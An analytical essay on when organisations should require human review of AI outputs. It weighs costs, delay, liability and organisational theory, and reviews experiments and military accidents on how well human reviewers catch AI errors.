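Self-reports may be least reliable in high-stakes sectors, where admitting to weak oversight can mean admitting to a breach of the rules. A bank manager may therefore have more reason to hide that nobody checks the AI's loan decisions than a marketing manager has to hide that nobody reads its slogans. If people in regulated sectors overstate their checks, surveys will make those sectors look stricter than they are.

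Regulators can test such claims. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms the FCA worked with while they were testing AI had added governance only after deploying their systems, and some had not adapted their monitoring as the systems changed. The FCA published these as examples of poor practice, so they do not show how common the problems are.

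Many of the sponsors also have something to sell. McKinsey and KPMG advise companies on AI, and a digital agency ran the survey of British marketing leaders. Anthropic's study used records instead of self-reports, but it covered only its own customers' agents.

The largest gap in these surveys is that none has a separate group for armed forces or intelligence agencies. McKinsey's 2024 survey included defence companies only as part of a 97-person group that also covered carmakers, electronics firms and chip makers. A weapons manufacturer can describe only its own checks, such as how its engineers review AI-written code, and not how a targeting officer checks a proposed target.

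Survey questions about human review may also become less informative as AI agents spread. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from banks and insurers said agents were challenging the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. A firm that followed this advice might report fewer human reviews while supervising its AI more thoroughly.

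### A comparison that could settle it

A fair test would compare the same task in different sectors. For example, researchers could study how hospitals, banks, newsrooms, software companies and military staffs check summaries of long documents written by the same AI system. Every organisation would use it to summarise both the minutes of routine meetings and documents where a mistake could do serious harm, such as a patient's history or a file on a possible target.

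Studying two kinds of document in each sector would separate the effect of the task's stakes from the effect of the sector's habits. If hospitals check patient histories closely but check meeting minutes as loosely as newsrooms do, the stakes of the task explain the difference. If hospitals also check minutes more closely than newsrooms do, something about the sector probably matters, such as its training or legal duties.

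Researchers would need several randomly chosen organisations in each sector, because one careful bank says little about banking. They would take their data from records of the work instead of asking managers:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Share checked | How many summaries a person opens and compares with the original |
| Depth | Time spent, the reviewer's expertise, and whether she forms her own view first |
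| Timing | Whether she finishes before anyone relies on the summary |
| Authority | What happens after she objects |

They should also plant known errors of similar difficulty in each sector, count how many the reviewers catch, and correct any they miss before anyone acts on them. To distinguish reliably between catch rates of 60% and 70% in two sectors, they would need about 350 planted errors in each. With one error in every 20 summaries, that means 7,000 summaries per sector. In practice they would need more, because each reviewer would see several of the errors, so the results would not be independent.

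Few organisations would volunteer for the test, since a poor result would be embarrassing, and those that did might be unusually careful. Regulators could require banks and hospitals to take part. Auditors with security clearance could test armed forces and intelligence agencies during exercises and publish only the rates.

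## Why are some organisations stricter than others?

High stakes are a reason to check AI closely, but checking also takes staff time and causes delay, and a reviewer may reject something that was right. An organisation that weighs all of this can sensibly require approval for a legal filing and still let a missile defence system fire by itself.

### When prior approval pays

A simple formula puts these costs and benefits together. Prior approval pays when

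p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × M

The left side is the expected benefit. It multiplies the chance that an output contains a serious error (p) by the chance that the reviewer catches it (d) and the loss avoided by catching it (L). The right side contains the cost of the check (c), the cost of waiting for it (w) and the expected cost of wrong overrides, which depends on the chance that the reviewer overrides a correct output (f) and the loss from doing so (M).

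As early as 2000, Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* proposed a similar test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test depends on how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the value of right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are. Lonkar's *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, which amounts to p × d × L > c. Lonkar adds that a practical version may need to include queue delays and errors that reviewers introduce (w and f here).

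The figures in the following table are invented, and f is zero for now.

| Case | p | d | L | Expected benefit | Cost | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing text | 2% | 70% | $200 | $2.80 | $5 for the check | No |
| Legal filing | 10% | 90% | $20,000 | $1,800 | $300 for the check | Yes |
| Missile defence | 1% | 30% | $100 million | $300,000 | $50 million for the delay | No |

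The marketing result depends heavily on how much an error would cost. Approval is worthwhile only if that figure is above about $357, so a company could be right to publish slogans without approval and still have someone approve every health claim. The filing result is less sensitive to changes in the estimates, because the benefit of approval is six times its cost. Approval would be worthwhile as long as more than 1.7% of filings contained a serious error.

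In the missile case, the error is firing at a friendly aircraft. The $50 million could represent a 5% higher chance of losing a $1 billion ship while the operator decides. Even if the operator caught every error, the benefit would be only $1 million. Requiring an operator to approve each shot would therefore be a mistake, even though the loss from an error is 5,000 times as large as in the legal case.

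Suppose the same air force plans a strike for next week, with the same error rate and possible loss, but the check and the delay together cost only $10,000. Approval is then worth thirty times its cost. When stakes are high, the case for automation over approval therefore grows with the cost of delay. This fits American rules that exempt some air defences from senior review. The missile defence system may still need oversight, which its crew can provide by setting its limits beforehand and watching it while it runs.

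Much guidance on oversight pays less attention to delay. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) recommend a person in the loop for medium and high risks and on the loop for low ones, although they accept that review can be too slow in an emergency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Reversibility fits easily into the formula because a reversible error causes a smaller loss. The list omits the cost of waiting, which determines the answer in the missile case.

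Wrong overrides matter most when the AI makes few errors. Suppose the lawyer strikes out a sound argument in 5% of correct filings, at a loss of $2,000 each time. This adds 0.9 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $90 to the $300 cost of review, and the total is still well below the $1,800 benefit. But if a better model cuts serious errors from 10% to 2%, the benefit falls to $360 while the total cost rises to $398. Review then costs more than it saves, though it would still be worthwhile if the lawyer never struck out sound arguments.

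Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) state in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases she sees. They studied a model that uses weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They calculated that reviewers would need to be right about 93% of the time to improve on the model. When they varied the reviewers' assumed accuracy, the break-even point was indeed between 90% and 95%.

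The right amount of checking can depend on the system's answer. In Yu and colleagues' main scenario, missing a dangerously warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. If the reviewer were perfect, a "safe" prediction would be worth checking when its chance of being wrong exceeded 1%, and a "too warm" prediction when that chance exceeded 33%. The costs are illustrative, but in declassification, too, one kind of error is much more serious than the other.

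### All, nothing or something in between

If every output carried the same risk, an organisation following the formula would approve all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches the same result for AI agents whose errors do no further damage. This changes when an agent builds on its own unreviewed work, because one error can then spoil many later steps. In one of the book's examples, the harm from an unreviewed action is only about a third of the cost of a review, but reviewing about a fifth of the actions is still worthwhile.

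Outputs usually also differ in risk, so it makes sense to check the riskiest. In the salmon study, reviewing every day would have cost at least 1 unit a day, compared with 0.596 for an automatic rule that accounted for the costs of errors. Reviewing only the 31% of days on which the model's confidence was too low given the costs involved reduced the cost to 0.416.

To check only some of an AI's outputs, reviewers need to know which ones are risky. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI on six kinds of document work from financial services. When the AI gave only its answers, reviewers had no basis for skipping any, so they would have had to read them all. When it also cited its sources and stated its confidence, they could skip about half, and the remaining errors stayed within 1% of the output in 17 of 20 set-ups. Two banks with equally cautious managers might therefore check very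 different shares of their AI's output because one bought a better tool. Most of the test documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so real paperwork would probably need more review.

A partial check of a single document can also be worthwhile. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts written by AI. Its instructions counted each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost, so a full check of nine look-ups saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, and switched between the two near that rate. But a single look-up caught about a third of the errors, so it would have saved time at error rates above about 1.6%. People may behave differently, but a manager who offers them only "full review" or "no review" also rules out partial checks that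 would be worthwhile.

Review also causes longer delays when reviewers are busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that time spent on one draft delays all the others in the queue, so drafts below a certain risk are not worth reviewing. Suppose a lawyer can check ten drafts an hour and they arrive at random. In a standard queueing model, waiting and review together take half an hour on average when eight drafts arrive each hour, but two hours when 9.5 arrive. An organisation may therefore loosen its checks because AI produces more material, even if the material is no safer. The software company that doubled its output did something similar when it let some changes through without human review.

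### A Pentagon memo that counts delay as a risk

A US counter-drone policy offers a partial test of the formula. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of systems that detect drones or bring them down. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo requires officials who review requests for these systems to treat delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system.

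The September memo concerns the approvals a system needs before a unit can use it, such as safety and legal reviews and permission to connect to networks and use a radio frequency. It leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, according to the department's press release, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A separate policy from December 2025, explained in the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, gives commanders discretion to act against drones within the United States. The September memo therefore does not allow a weapon to fire with less human control than before.

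The memo follows the formula's logic closely. Officials are to grant interim approvals where tests show low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless something important has changed, which avoids checks that would probably find nothing new. To shorten the wait, officials should generally finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

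Slow approval of equipment does harm here, but faster approval would not have solved the problems inspectors found when they visited ten military sites where drones had intruded. Several sites were unable to respond or limited in how they could, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon gives base commanders more control on countering drones*. These difficulties came from gaps in the sites' legal status and from confusion about the rules.

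The memo is also meant to change what officials stand to lose. An official may face an inquiry if she approves a jammer that then disrupts a nearby airport, but seldom if she leaves the request unanswered, even if a drone films the base in the meantime. The memo requires her to sign an explanation for every refusal and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If she has not acted within 30 days, the unit must notify the secretary's office. A corrected version of 5 November, which changed the handling of legal reviews, directs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent. However, an official who must justify every refusal may start approving systems she doubts.

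The memo is limited evidence for the formula. It shows what the secretary wants officials to do, but they may not do it. And some counter-drone equipment, such as hand-held jammers, is quite simple, so the memo supports the general reasoning about approval and delay more than any claim about AI.

### Who bears the loss

Organisations often skip checks that the formula shows are worth making. Nobody looked up the 15 books on the 2025 summer reading list, which would have taken about 15 minutes. If that check cost $10 and a list full of invented books did $10,000 of damage to a newspaper's reputation (both figures are guesses), the check would have covered its cost even if only one list in 900 contained such an error and the editor caught nine in ten.

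One reason is that whoever decides whether to check may not bear the loss. In another invented example, a benefits office uses AI that wrongly refuses 5% of applicants, each of whom loses $3,000. A caseworker would catch 60% of these errors, so reviewing one application saves applicants an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $3,000 = $90 and costs the office $15. But if few people appeal and a wrong refusal costs the office only $200 on average, the review saves the office $6, so a manager who looks only at the budget will drop it.

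Liability gives organisations a reason to check their AI systems' work by making them pay for more of the harm. Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed, and American judges have fined lawyers for citing cases invented by AI. This helps to explain why a law firm might check more than a welfare office does, even though wrongly refusing someone benefits can do more damage than a bad citation. The law firm's opponent is looking for errors and can afford to take them to a judge, while the refused applicant may not know that software was involved.

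Liability can also encourage checks that catch no errors. If an organisation can blame the employee who clicked "approve", her approval protects it whether or not she had time to read the file. Kandikatla and Radeljić discuss this danger in medicine as a "moral crumple zone", where putting people in the loop can leave clinicians and patients taking the blame for failures of a system they could not understand. A rule that holds the organisation responsible, as well as the employee, gives it more reason to make the check work.

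### Habits, rivals and public trust

Many of the strictest checks on AI, such as lawyers' duty to vouch for their filings and the double reading of mammograms, are older than the AI they now cover. Organisations that already had these checks mostly had to decide whether to relax them. Marketing teams had no comparable professional duty for everyday social media posts, so they had to create a check or do without one.

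Competition can push organisations to check less, even when all of them would prefer more checking. Suppose two rival firms could each spend $1 million on checks that prevent $3 million of harm to themselves. If only one of them checks, it releases its product later and loses $4 million of business to the other. Each firm therefore does better by skipping the checks, whatever its rival does. Both skip them and lose $3 million each, instead of the $1 million each would have spent on checks. A rule binding both firms would solve the problem, which is one argument for regulation or an agreement between them. Armed forces face a similar problem without a regulator above them, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 cites adversaries' progress as a possible reason for completely autonomous systems.

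Public institutions also need people to accept their decisions. A benefits office may keep caseworkers involved because applicants would resent a refusal that no person had considered, even if the caseworkers rarely change a decision. The same need may explain why a Pentagon official promised that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, although the department's directive requires less. This motive can lead to real oversight or only to the appearance of it. Kandikatla and Radeljić complain that companies sometimes promote ethical AI more as marketing than as a standard they enforce.

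### Decisions that belong to people

Some people think humans should make certain decisions, however accurate the machine is. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and a Senate committee has proposed barring AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. A defendant might likewise insist that a human judge sentence her, even if software would be more consistent.

On this view, a person should decide even if, as a reviewer, she never catches an error. Treating the loss as infinite in the formula would not capture this, because approval would still be worthwhile only if she might catch one. One argument for the view is that someone about to lose her liberty or her life is owed a decision by somebody who can understand what that means and answer for it. The principle limits what an organisation may delegate, and costs and benefits settle only the choices that remain.

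The main objection to requiring human judgement is that it can lead to more deaths. If a machine distinguished soldiers from civilians better than tired 20-year-olds do, the requirement would mean more civilians killed. The objection has less force in sentencing or nuclear launch, where people disagree about what the right decision is and no large record of outcomes could prove the machine better. In either case, the requirement is met only if a person actually makes the decision, which a judge who signs whatever the software proposes does not do.

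### High-reliability organisations

Costs and principles do not fully explain why one organisation carries out its checks and another lets them lapse. Three theories of organisations, all older than modern AI, offer different explanations.

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. Karl Weick soon joined them, Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on research on American air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and a Californian power company. These organisations were far more reliable than organisation theory predicted.

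Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, argued that high-reliability organisations avoid serious failures through "collective mindfulness". Their staff look for small signs of failure and distrust simple explanations, and authority tends to pass to whoever knows most about the problem. If the theory is right, organisations where a serious failure would be intolerable will check AI strictly in practice as well as on paper, using well-trained reviewers who have the power to stop the work.

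Breast screening fits this prediction well, since a specialist still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial. Banks' use of independent validators fits it too. But the theory does not explain why three of ten Pentagon officials could not say whether anyone would monitor their AI project after deployment, even though the US military's own aircraft carriers helped to inspire the theory. The speed of feedback may explain the difference. A carrier's crew sees a bad landing at once, while a team building targeting software may not learn for years that the software fails in some conditions.

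The researchers also chose organisations that had already succeeded, so their work shows little about how an ordinary organisation could become like them. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both this school and its main rival, the theory of normal accidents. Reliability also doesn't guarantee safety, because an office can follow its review procedure perfectly every day and still do harm if the procedure checks for the wrong thing.

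### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the rival theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody fully foresees and are also "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Careful staff can make such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out. Extra safeguards can even help cause them, because they make the system more complicated and encourage people to rely on each other.

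This theory predicts accidents like the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly planes, because the crews had very little time to question the system's output. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began as an authorised test, also fits the theory. The theory supports Gaube and colleagues' worry that a second overseer may make it less clear who is responsible. Instead of adding reviewers, it suggests slowing a system down, for example by holding decisions overnight, or separating its parts.

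Perrow was trying to explain accidents, so his theory does little to explain why a bank checks AI output more than a newspaper does. It also fits simple failures badly, such as the summer reading list, which involved nothing complex or fast. A quick search would have exposed the invented books.

### Rules kept for show

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them, then keep those rules separate from daily work so that they do not interfere with it. A school, hospital or ministry with the expected committees and procedures looks responsible, whether or not these change anything. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that written rules will be strictest where regulators and the public are watching. Practice should differ most from the rules where outsiders cannot easily see whether a check works.

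This helps explain why human review at some public agencies and employers existed on paper but often had little effect in practice, as in Polish job centres, Australia's Robodebt scheme and recruitment at many British employers. It may also explain why some companies count someone as a human in the loop even if that person is only nominally available and rarely called on.

Ben Green, whom Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, argues that people cannot provide the oversight that government policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty and controversial algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. He proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard. If he is right, adding a reviewer can do harm even when she catches a few errors, because her presence helps the agency justify a system it should have rejected.

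But a gap between rules and practice does not prove that anyone adopted the rules for show. A manager may sincerely want careful review and then receive twice the work with the same staff. The theory also does not easily explain checks that people carry out when no outsider is looking. Programmers at the software company with the doubled target commented slightly more on AI-written code than on other code, though no regulator required them to.

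## Do human checks catch AI errors?

Human approval protects people only if reviewers catch a good share of the errors without overriding too many correct outputs. Researchers have measured both in experiments, and investigators have reconstructed a few military accidents in detail. The results vary so widely between tasks that an average catch rate would mean little.

### People and AI, together and alone

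*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of −0.23 is small, equivalent to an average performer dropping from the 50th percentile to about the 41st.

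| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

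People working with AI did much better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This comparison is demanding because a manager has to choose between a person and an AI system before knowing which will do better.

Whether human involvement reduced errors depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so involving them raised errors from the AI's 27 per 100 reviews to 31. With birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so involving them cut errors from 27 per 100 pictures to ten.

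Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI. The figures are consistent with this, but the researchers did not test it directly. They also found that showing people an explanation of the AI's answer or its level of confidence made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging because the EU's AI Act relies partly on overseers being able to interpret a system's output.

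The gain from people and AI creating content together could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. But the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. This may be because creative work is easier to divide, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both did the whole task, and the person then chose between the two answers. The gain is also weak evidence about error-catching in newsrooms, since a better-written article can still contain an invented quotation.

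The same oversight rule can have opposite effects in different sectors. A linguist who knows a dialect better than the software does will probably improve its translations, while a bank employee who overrides a good fraud detector may make the results worse. So a sector that requires less human approval could make fewer errors than a stricter one. In the Swedish mammography trial, specialists who could read the images unaided made the final decision, which may help to explain why combining human and AI judgement worked there.

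Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight, while many organisations employ reviewers mainly to prevent the worst ones. Suppose an AI system makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, two of them dangerous. A reviewer corrects both dangerous errors and one minor one, but introduces six new minor errors. An experiment that counted only correct answers would show her making the results worse, because total errors rise from ten to 13, yet she has probably made the system safer.

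The experiments ended in mid-2023, months after ChatGPT's release, so few can have involved language models like today's. If AI has since overtaken people at a task, a human check that once improved results may now make them worse.

### Friend or foe

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, reacted to AI advice in a simple military task, deciding whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

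Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those who knew least about AI switched after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. This rate peaked at 25% among people with some knowledge of AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

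Changing an answer does not always indicate automation bias, because the advice may be right. Participants also had reason to accept help, having got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. More worryingly, they cared little about the adviser's record. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised switching by less than two percentage points.

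Members of the public do not normally identify aircraft for an army, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been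 tested extensively.

Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered for a small course bonus, and they answered three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right. Results from students at a screen may also not hold for officers in a war, who can be tired, afraid or under orders to hurry.

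Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust of AI was more common than automation bias. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a right answer in such a round would count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment should have produced about 524 rounds of AI advice in total (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions), and the analysis contains 516, so few rounds seem to have been left out.

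Neither experiment tested errors of omission, where people overlook something because the machine did not flag it. An intelligence analyst who never opens the messages her software filters out runs this risk every day.

### Two planes over Iraq

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, supervisors had the authority to intervene but too little time and information. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly had failed, and the Patriot system classified the jet as a radar-homing missile.

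The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to a UK government summary of the inquiry. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not taught them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the jet's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

The crew also lacked an independent source to check the screen against. SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* reports that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew did not have the full picture of the airspace. The Cove concludes that with fuller information they would have been more likely to override the classification. The American investigation found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

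Afterwards, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made them ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed.

About a week after the first accident, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired at once. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

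The officer could have prevented the launch, but he did not know or had forgotten that his order would cause it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

A stricter rule then barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission from the Air Force, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but it made the system nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which usually arrive too quickly for units to get permission. Fortunately, Iraq launched no more of them.

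The crews also had to identify a few missiles among many friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major combat, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, according to SpaceNews. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would be false. A crew trained to trust the system would have had little reason to expect such a high proportion of false alarms.

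The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more involvement and control. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army bought and developed the software. Problems with identifying friendly aircraft had already appeared in training exercises, but developers tested how operators coped with the system only near the end of development, when it was too late to change the basic design.

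An earlier disaster supports his view that giving people control is not enough. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the plane climbing, but the crew reported it descending, as an attacking jet might. Ding notes that the display did not show whether a plane was gaining or losing height, so operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a fight. An engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued years earlier for adding this information.

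Patriot and Aegis used older software, so their technical faults may not recur in modern AI, but the demands on human supervisors have changed less. Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated system, because doing so requires staying alert through long quiet periods and understanding the whole situation the moment something happens.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

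In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) compared 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He warns that, as a result, oversight rules may mainly make faulty algorithms look legitimate.

Much of Green's evidence comes from policing and courts. Police in London who checked live facial recognition matches believed them about three times as often as the matches were correct. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Many also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In medicine, Green cites Kiani and colleagues (2020), who found that an algorithm's mistakes made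 pathologists' judgements worse.

Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who check a system's output. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so detectives would have had to reject 24 out of 25 matches from a system they had not chosen. Green argues that those who bought and sold the system should answer for the arrest.

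One critic finds a contradiction in a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if the score must not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if the score may change a sentence, judges have to catch its errors using their own discretion.

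Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and that its proposed overseers can do their job, first in tests with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use it. An agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the report. This process would make the agency's leaders responsible for the system. However, agencies might treat the report as a formality, as some American agencies appear to have done with their AI inventories.

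Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. It is most convincing for predictions about a person's future, where the reviewer has nothing to check the answer against. A lawyer can look up a citation, but when a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people improved on AI where they were better at the task, and Green himself mentions a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. His point about blame does not depend on how well people perform.

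### What improves a check

One could reply to Green that governments should design oversight better instead of giving up on it. He accepts that some improvement is likely. The most promising measure he mentions is having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's answer, which experiments have found can improve the result.

In both aircraft studies, people made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, so the results may understate how often people follow bad advice when they see it first. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order helped. Judging first also takes longer than reading a suggestion, and it helps little when the reviewer is less accurate than the AI. Someone who judges hotel reviews correctly about 55% of the time starts with an answer that is often wrong, and then has to choose between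 it and one that is more likely to be right.

Horowitz and Kahn found that participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds when the advice came from AI. This suggests that people rely on AI more when a task is hard, although that may be sensible if they can see less of the aircraft. Giving reviewers fewer items is the simplest remedy for overload, but time is not their only constraint. Kahn and colleagues say that early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review each AI-suggested target were probably wrong, and that the errors reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept, which more time per target would not have changed.

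Too little work causes a different problem. After the Patriot accidents, the general in charge of air defence training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A lighter workload would not have helped his crews, who needed practice at handling rare emergencies.

Planted test errors can provide some of that practice. If an AI system makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who reads 50 outputs a day will see a mistake about once every 20 working days. With an error planted in every 100 outputs, she would see a planted one about every two days. Lyell and Coiera's (2016) review of earlier experiments, which Kahn and colleagues cite, supports this reasoning. People made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

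Planted errors have to resemble real ones to test reviewers well. In tests of the Aegis system before the Vincennes disaster, crews could work out roughly when and where a simulated threat would come from, because aircraft left the area beforehand. A good score in such a test is weak evidence of how reviewers would cope with a surprise. The Army later added incidents like the 2003 shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomed these changes but thought the training was still too short.

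Reviewers also need real power to refuse, or the errors they notice will go through anyway. The judges in Green's examples had that power but often used it badly, and the officer in the second Patriot accident had it but didn't understand what the system would do. Power to refuse therefore helps most when reviewers understand the system and have a source of evidence outside it, such as the radio link that the first Patriot crew lacked.

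Organisations can lose the skill needed to check AI without noticing. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating part of a job can make the rest harder while people's abilities decline. The Army made this problem worse after the 1991 Gulf War, when it reduced Patriot crews' training and experience because it trusted the system's automatic mode. Since this was a staffing decision, it doesn't show how quickly skills fade through using automation. A reviewer who starts out better than the AI can slowly become worse than it, and her corrections then begin to do harm.

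A more radical change would divide the work in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is better at and people do the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tried this. The average effect was positive (+0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, so the true effect could be anywhere from a substantial loss to a large gain.

### When errors become rare and convincing

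Most of this evidence predates current AI systems. Green's examples are mainly risk scores and facial recognition from before 2022. The aircraft experiments used a fictional AI, so the age of the technology matters less there. But people who now use chatbots every day may react differently from those surveyed in 2022.

Newer AI systems may be harder to check. Kahn and colleagues note that modern AI often fails by producing something false but plausible. If it also makes fewer mistakes, Lyell and Coiera's finding implies that people will miss a larger share of those that remain. The total harm could still fall. For example, if errors drop from 100 to 20 and reviewers catch 30% of them instead of 60%, the number that get through falls from 40 to 14.

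*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how this trust builds up. Each good answer makes a user rely on the system a little more, while serious failures are too rare to correct that reliance. The paper calls the growing gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt". It presents an argument and a literature review but no new measurements, so it cannot show how large the gap is in practice.

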